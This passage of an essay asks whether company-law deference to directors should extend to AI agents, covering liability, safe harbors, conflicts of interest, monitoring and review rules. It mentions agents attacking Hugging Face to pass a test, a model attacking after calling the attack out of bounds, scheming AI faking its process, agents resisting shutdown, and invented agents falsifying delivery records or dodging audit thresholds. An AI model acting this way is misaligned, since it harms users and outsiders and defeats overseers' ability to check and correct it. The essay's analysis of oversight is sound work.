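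A good process helps even less against some claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state's claims include negligence and strict liability. Under strict liability, a company can be made to pay for harm from a defective product however careful it was. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". The business judgment rule wouldn't protect him from such a claim, because the state isn't suing on behalf of OpenAI's shareholders.

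### Safe harbors for developers

Legislators can give developers some of the protection that directors have. Texas did so in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026 and includes a safe harbor, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI that is intended to encourage crime or self-harm, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The Act also presumes that a company used reasonable care, much as Delaware courts presume that directors were informed.

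A company also has a defense if it discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attacks on the system. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognized framework for managing AI risks, such as that of the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology. This gives developers a reason to look for problems they might otherwise prefer not to find.

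The defense covers only violations of that Act, so someone harmed by an AI system in Texas can still sue for negligence. The developer's test records would then be evidence of care that the court could accept or reject. A broader safe harbor would be riskier, because the federal framework describes how to identify, measure and manage risks but doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach. A developer could follow every step and still run a dangerous test.

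The Texas defense also applies when a company learns of a violation from someone else's feedback, so a developer could apparently use it after the victim reported the problem. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from such a report.

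## Whether the case for deference carries over to AI agents

Belcastro (2019), in *Getting on Board with Robots*, asked how the business judgment rule should apply to an AI that sits on a company's board. Few others have asked this directly. Langenbucher, like Montagnani and Passador, writes about deference to human directors who use AI. Most people who apply the law of agents and fiduciaries to AI study how to make the software behave well, rather than when to accept a decision it has already made. Their work still helps, because each reason courts have for deferring assumes something about the person who decides or the person who judges, and some of these assumptions don't hold for AI.

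### Loyalty

Courts defer to directors only after checking for conflicts of interest, using facts such as whether a director owns shares in a supplier. Velasco explains that a director without a conflict mostly wants what the shareholders want, so judges can focus on directors who don't.

An AI agent owns no shares, and in the final version of *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current agents pursue interests of their own. But an agent can still serve the interests of others, such as its developer, which is usually a business seeking its own profits. For instance, the agent might use the food company's confidential prices to train new models. A reviewer can check for some of these conflicts in the ordinary way. If the developer also owns a packaging firm and the agent recommends that firm, the food company should be as suspicious as a court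 would be of a director who sells to the company he directs.

Aims an agent picked up in training are much harder to check. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no financial stake in the attack. They were trying to pass a test, and a register of interests would not have shown how far they would go to pass.

Kolt mentions a possible answer adapted from a proposal in privacy law, a "rebuttable presumption of disloyalty" under which an agent would have to explain how its actions serve the user. This is the opposite of Delaware's presumption and closer to the entire fairness test. But an agent's explanation may not be its real reason, so the company would have to check it against other evidence, as a court checks whether a price was fair. The company would then be reviewing the merits of the agent's actions and no longer deferring to the agent.

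Company law also lets someone without a conflict of interest approve the deal. An employee could approve an agent's largest purchases, or a second AI could approve every purchase, though a copy of the same model may share the first one's flaws. Kolt warns that AI monitors can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and that people may come to rely too heavily on the arrangement.

Even a loyal agent may not deserve deference. Kolt observes that human agents usually cause harm through bad motives, while AI agents often cause it through incompetence, especially on unfamiliar tasks. The business judgment rule excuses honest misjudgments by loyal directors. If Kolt is right, a similar rule for AI would excuse the failures users have most reason to worry about.

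### Caution

Directors may turn down good risks because they would bear much of the loss and receive little of the gain, but AI agents have no savings to lose. Kolt quotes the law professor Mark Lemley and his co-author Bryan Casey, who say that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize".

Developers can still make an agent timid by mistake. Take the project that costs $100 million and returns $250 million with probability 0.6. If training counts gains and losses at face value, the average reward for accepting is 0.6 × 150 − 0.4 × 100, or 50, and the agent learns to accept. If training counts each lost dollar k times, the average is

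90 − 40k

which is negative once k is above 2.25. A developer who tripled the penalty for losses after one embarrassing failure would therefore train the agent to refuse a good project. But the developer can simply lower the penalty again. Nobody can adjust a director's fear of being sued so precisely.

Bad luck can still mislead an agent that learns from only a few results. A set of 16 independent attempts at this project would lose money overall about 6% of the time, while a set of 1,000 would almost never do so. Nakayashiki's experiment showed the danger of learning from a single failure, though the best models tested never made that mistake.

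Executive pay can give executives a financial stake in their results. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection to doing the same for AI agents, which is that an AI that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.

Delaware law requires directors to take ordinary care but, as Velasco explains, holds them liable only for gross negligence. One reason for this gap is that liability for ordinary negligence might discourage good people from serving. Training an AI agent doesn't require the same gap, because the agent can't resign and a developer can correct a slightly careless search without ruining anyone.

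The argument from caution also assumes that the people protected want more risk. Many users of AI agents, unlike shareholders, can't spread their risk. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, imagines a client who tells an AI adviser to maximize her wealth at retirement. The adviser chooses an extremely risky strategy because it has the highest expected return, but she wanted to retire comfortably. If it put her whole pension into the project above, her money would grow by half on average, but she would have a 40% chance of losing everything. She would want her agent to be more cautious than a company director.

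The people who build and use agents can still fear liability. That may be a reason to protect them, as Texas does, but it isn't a reason to judge the agent leniently.

### Reviewers who understand neither the merits nor the process

Courts review process partly because they find it easier to judge than the merits of a decision. People who oversee AI agents may be unable to judge either. Kolt points out that a company may not know enough to tell whether an outside engineer followed the right safety standards, and an AI agent may also work too fast for anyone to keep up with. Human oversight is also awkward because it asks people to check systems that developers built to outperform them.

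Carlsmith, a philosopher who helped write Claude's Constitution, considers this problem in an essay on using AI to do AI safety research. He distinguishes between evaluation that focuses on an output and evaluation that focuses on the process behind it. For example, you can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking its contents or by asking how it was written. Most real evaluation does some of both.

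His terms don't quite match the legal ones. Checking an output is closer to merits review than to outcome review, because a reader can judge a piece of research before anyone acts on it. His idea of process is also wider than a court's, since it includes how developers trained the AI, how it behaves on other tasks, and what researchers can learn by examining its internal workings.

Carlsmith notes that people reviewing a colleague's work often have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do it well. They may lack such evidence about an AI, so they need to be better at checking its output. The problem is worst if the AI is scheming, that is, secretly working to gain power. Such an AI might manipulate the evidence about its process, in which case Carlsmith says output checks "need to make up the difference".

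When courts defer, they fall back on reviewing how a decision was made instead of its merits. Carlsmith doesn't discuss legal deference, but his argument suggests that reviewing process is a poor substitute for reviewing merits when whoever is under review can fake the process.

Whether reviewers can judge the output depends on the kind of work. Carlsmith thinks judging is easiest where a single number measures success. It is harder in science, though experiments and mathematical proofs help, and hardest for questions in philosophy or about the distant future, where people can do little except think and argue. He is therefore more optimistic about automating safety research that researchers can test by experiment, and would use it to improve the methods for checking safety research that they can't test this way.

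Anyone can check an invoice against a contract, so the food company has no reason to defer to its agent on invoices. The $40 million purchase is much harder to judge because it will make or lose money only once, perhaps years later. Bratton and Sepe's argument about value applies here almost unchanged, and it is the best reason from company law for deferring to an agent.

### Testing how developers train the agent

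Kalai (2025), in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, proposes looking at an earlier process. Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, would test the program that developers use to train a model, instead of testing one finished model. The proposal works like this:

1. Build many simulated worlds, each with its own training data and simulated inhabitants.
2. Write a definition of failure for each world, such as unfair treatment or an AI taking control.
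3. Run the whole training program separately in each world, and let the resulting model act there.
4. Count the failures.

Suppose the training program would fail in 1% of such worlds. It would then have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 independent tests. If it passes all 300, developers can be fairly confident that it would fail in fewer than 1% of such worlds.

The weak point, as Kalai acknowledges, is the assumption that the real world resembles the simulated ones. The simulations may be too simple, running the training so many times would be expensive, and developers would have to agree to do it. Even a 1% chance of failure may be far too high if the failure is an AI taking control.

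Despite the title, this is a form of outcome review, because each test depends on what happens in the simulated world. It avoids two of the usual drawbacks, since nobody gets hurt and the developers can repeat the tests. Kalai doesn't discuss deference either, but a company might reasonably give more freedom to an agent whose training had passed such tests, just as shareholders might trust directors more if they could first watch them run 300 other companies.

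### Hiding the result and running the decision again

Belcastro quotes England's Lord Chancellor, who said in 1742 that it was "by no means just" for a judge to decide, after a bad outcome, that the directors must have foreseen it. A company reviewing an AI agent can avoid much of this injustice by not telling the reviewer the outcome.

Suppose the agent bought the $40 million supplier and the customer then went bankrupt. The company could cut off the agent's log just before the purchase and mix it with logs from successful purchases. The reviewer would then write down estimates of the chance of renewal and a fair price before learning what happened. A model could be the reviewer if its training data ended before the bankruptcy.

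The company could also rerun the agent many times from the point just before the purchase. Suppose the agent never opened the customer's contract. Skipping it in three of 100 reruns would be an occasional slip, but skipping it in 80 would be a habit that the company should fix before the agent buys anything else. Rerunning the agent after the fix would show whether it worked.

A reviewer who can't see the result still doesn't know what the supplier was worth, so hiding the result weakens one argument for deference but not Bratton and Sepe's.

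### Many decisions by the same agent

Over thousands of independent orders, an agent's failure rate becomes better evidence than its written records of its decisions. But the failure rate has to come from the same agent. If the developer replaces the underlying model, 200 successes by the old version may not be much evidence of how the new one will perform.

Results can also be consistently good by the wrong measure. Nay imagines a second version of the retirement adviser, which makes the client steadily richer on paper. When she retires, she finds she can't sell her investments without making their price collapse, a problem she wouldn't have seen in a longer record of paper gains.

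Shareholders can tolerate bold directors partly because different boards make different mistakes, but 100 companies that use the same agent may all make the same mistake at once. In the extreme case where their projects succeed or fail together, an investor with a stake in each has in effect made a single bet, with a 40% chance of losing everything. How closely real agents' mistakes coincide is an empirical question, but a model, unlike a director, can be copied as often as its developer likes.

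### Who votes and who bears the loss

Nobody elects an AI agent, but a company can stop using one, much as an investor can sell shares. Kolt warns that stopping may be expensive if the agent does important work, and difficult if it resists. Developers care about their reputations, and some scholars think they could train their agents to take those reputations into account. But customers usually see an agent's results and seldom see its logs, so reputational pressure encourages good results more than good process.

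People outside the relationship have even less influence. In Nay's most extreme example, an adviser that is entirely loyal to its client makes her rich by betting that certain companies' shares will fall and then causing a plane crash that affects those companies. Kolt therefore considers loyalty to a single user too narrow a goal. An agent running an online shop, for example, might discriminate unfairly between customers or buy goods that do serious environmental damage. Kolt leaves open whose interests agents should serve.

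In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) write that law and computer science both have well-developed ideas about how to make an agent do what its principal wants and no more. The law of agency also covers an agent's dealings with third parties.

Velasco's test is whether weaker enforcement benefits the people a duty protects. A user might well benefit, because reviewing 10,000 small decisions at $50 each would cost $500,000. Outsiders would get none of that saving and would bear some of the harm the reviews might have prevented.

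### Limits set in advance

Some proposals would reduce the number of decisions that need excusing. Nay suggests giving AI agents instructions based on legal standards such as fiduciary duty, because a short phrase can convey a lot of shared meaning. Detailed rules are harder to write than they look. In an experiment he cites, 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of speed limits, and their programs issued significantly different numbers of tickets from the same data.

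Nay also tested whether models could recognize fiduciary obligations in situations drawn from American court opinions. The latest OpenAI model in January 2023 was right 78% of the time, while a model from 2020 was right 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Current models would presumably do much better. But a model can recognize a duty without obeying it, as Mythos 5 did when it said that an attack was out of bounds and then attacked anyway.

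In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose using the law of agency as a list of harms and letting engineers find ways to avoid them. One way is through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to request services from each other. For example, a bank's API could refuse any payment above $10,000, regardless of why the agent requested it. Desai and Riedl also argue that computer science lacks the law's duty of loyalty and should include it when training models. They want agents to explain their actions, including beforehand, so that users can stop mistakes as well as reverse them. Their aim is to prevent harm, which is separate from deciding when to excuse it.

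### Three rules and four invented cases

Suppose the food company is choosing among three rules for deciding whether to keep trusting its agent. Under the first, the company looks only at results. Under the second, it looks only at whether the agent followed and recorded a careful process.

Under the third rule, conditional deference, the company accepts a decision if the agent stayed within its authority, its record matches independent evidence, nobody could easily check whether the decision was right, and no outsider faced a serious risk. If any condition fails, the company reviews the decision on its merits. It looks into cases after a large loss, a surprisingly good result or a complaint, and some cases at random.

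| Invented case | Results only | Process only | Deference on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-researched trade loses $2 million | Faults the agent, wrongly | Clears it, rightly | Investigates, then clears it |
| The agent alters delivery records to meet a target | Clears it, wrongly | Clears it, wrongly, if the file leaves out the changes | Faults it if someone investigates |
| A carefully recorded plan poisons wells | Clears it, wrongly, if only the company's profit counts | Clears it, wrongly | Faults it, but perhaps too late |
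| The agent overpays 10,000 invoices by $12 | Clears each payment, wrongly | Clears each payment, wrongly | Faults it once someone checks an invoice |

The agent buys sunflower oil in advance. The evidence supports a 70% chance of gaining $3 million and a 30% chance of losing $2 million, so the expected gain is $1.5 million. The price then falls, and a company that looks only at results would punish a good decision. Under either of the other two rules, the company would judge this decision correctly, but it could easily miss a bad one. If the agent had misread the evidence and the chance of a gain was really 30%, the trade would have had an expected loss of $500,000, and a careful record might still have protected it.

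In the delivery records case, the agent has to deliver 95% of orders on time. It delivers 88% and changes the recorded times so that the figure reads 97%. The result looks excellent, and the agent's own account may leave out the changes. Under the third rule, the sudden improvement might prompt someone to compare the records with customers' receipts. If nobody noticed the improvement, random checks on 5% of days would have a 95% chance of catching an agent that changed the records every day for 60 days, but only a 5% chance of catching one that did it on a single day.

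The agent finds a cheaper way to dispose of cleaning fluid, which saves the company $300,000. Its file accurately records a one-in-four chance of $4 million in damage to the neighbors' wells, and the damage happens. The expected harm was $1 million, so the plan was a bad one, however well the agent documented it. Counting the neighbors' losses would improve the first rule, but the same plan would still pass whenever the wells were undamaged, which is three times out of four. The third rule gives the right verdict, but the investigation begins with a complaint made after the damage. To prevent the damage, someone would have to see the plan before the agent carried it out, as Desai and Riedl suggest.

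In the invoice example, the agent misunderstands a discount and overpays each of 10,000 invoices by $12, or $120,000 in total. No single loss is large enough to notice, and every file is complete, so an auditor who checked only the process could read them all without finding a problem. Comparing a single invoice with the contract would reveal the mistake and cost $50. If the agent had overpaid only one invoice in 100, checking about 300 at random would cost $15,000 and give a 95% chance of finding at least one overpayment.

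The third rule makes fewer mistakes in these cases, but its accuracy depends on where the company sets its thresholds. If an investigation starts only after a loss of $1 million, ten losses of $900,000 will go unexamined unless someone adds them up. An agent trained on the results of these investigations could also learn to keep each loss just below the threshold. The company would then need to keep some of its checks out of training so that the agent couldn't learn to avoid them.
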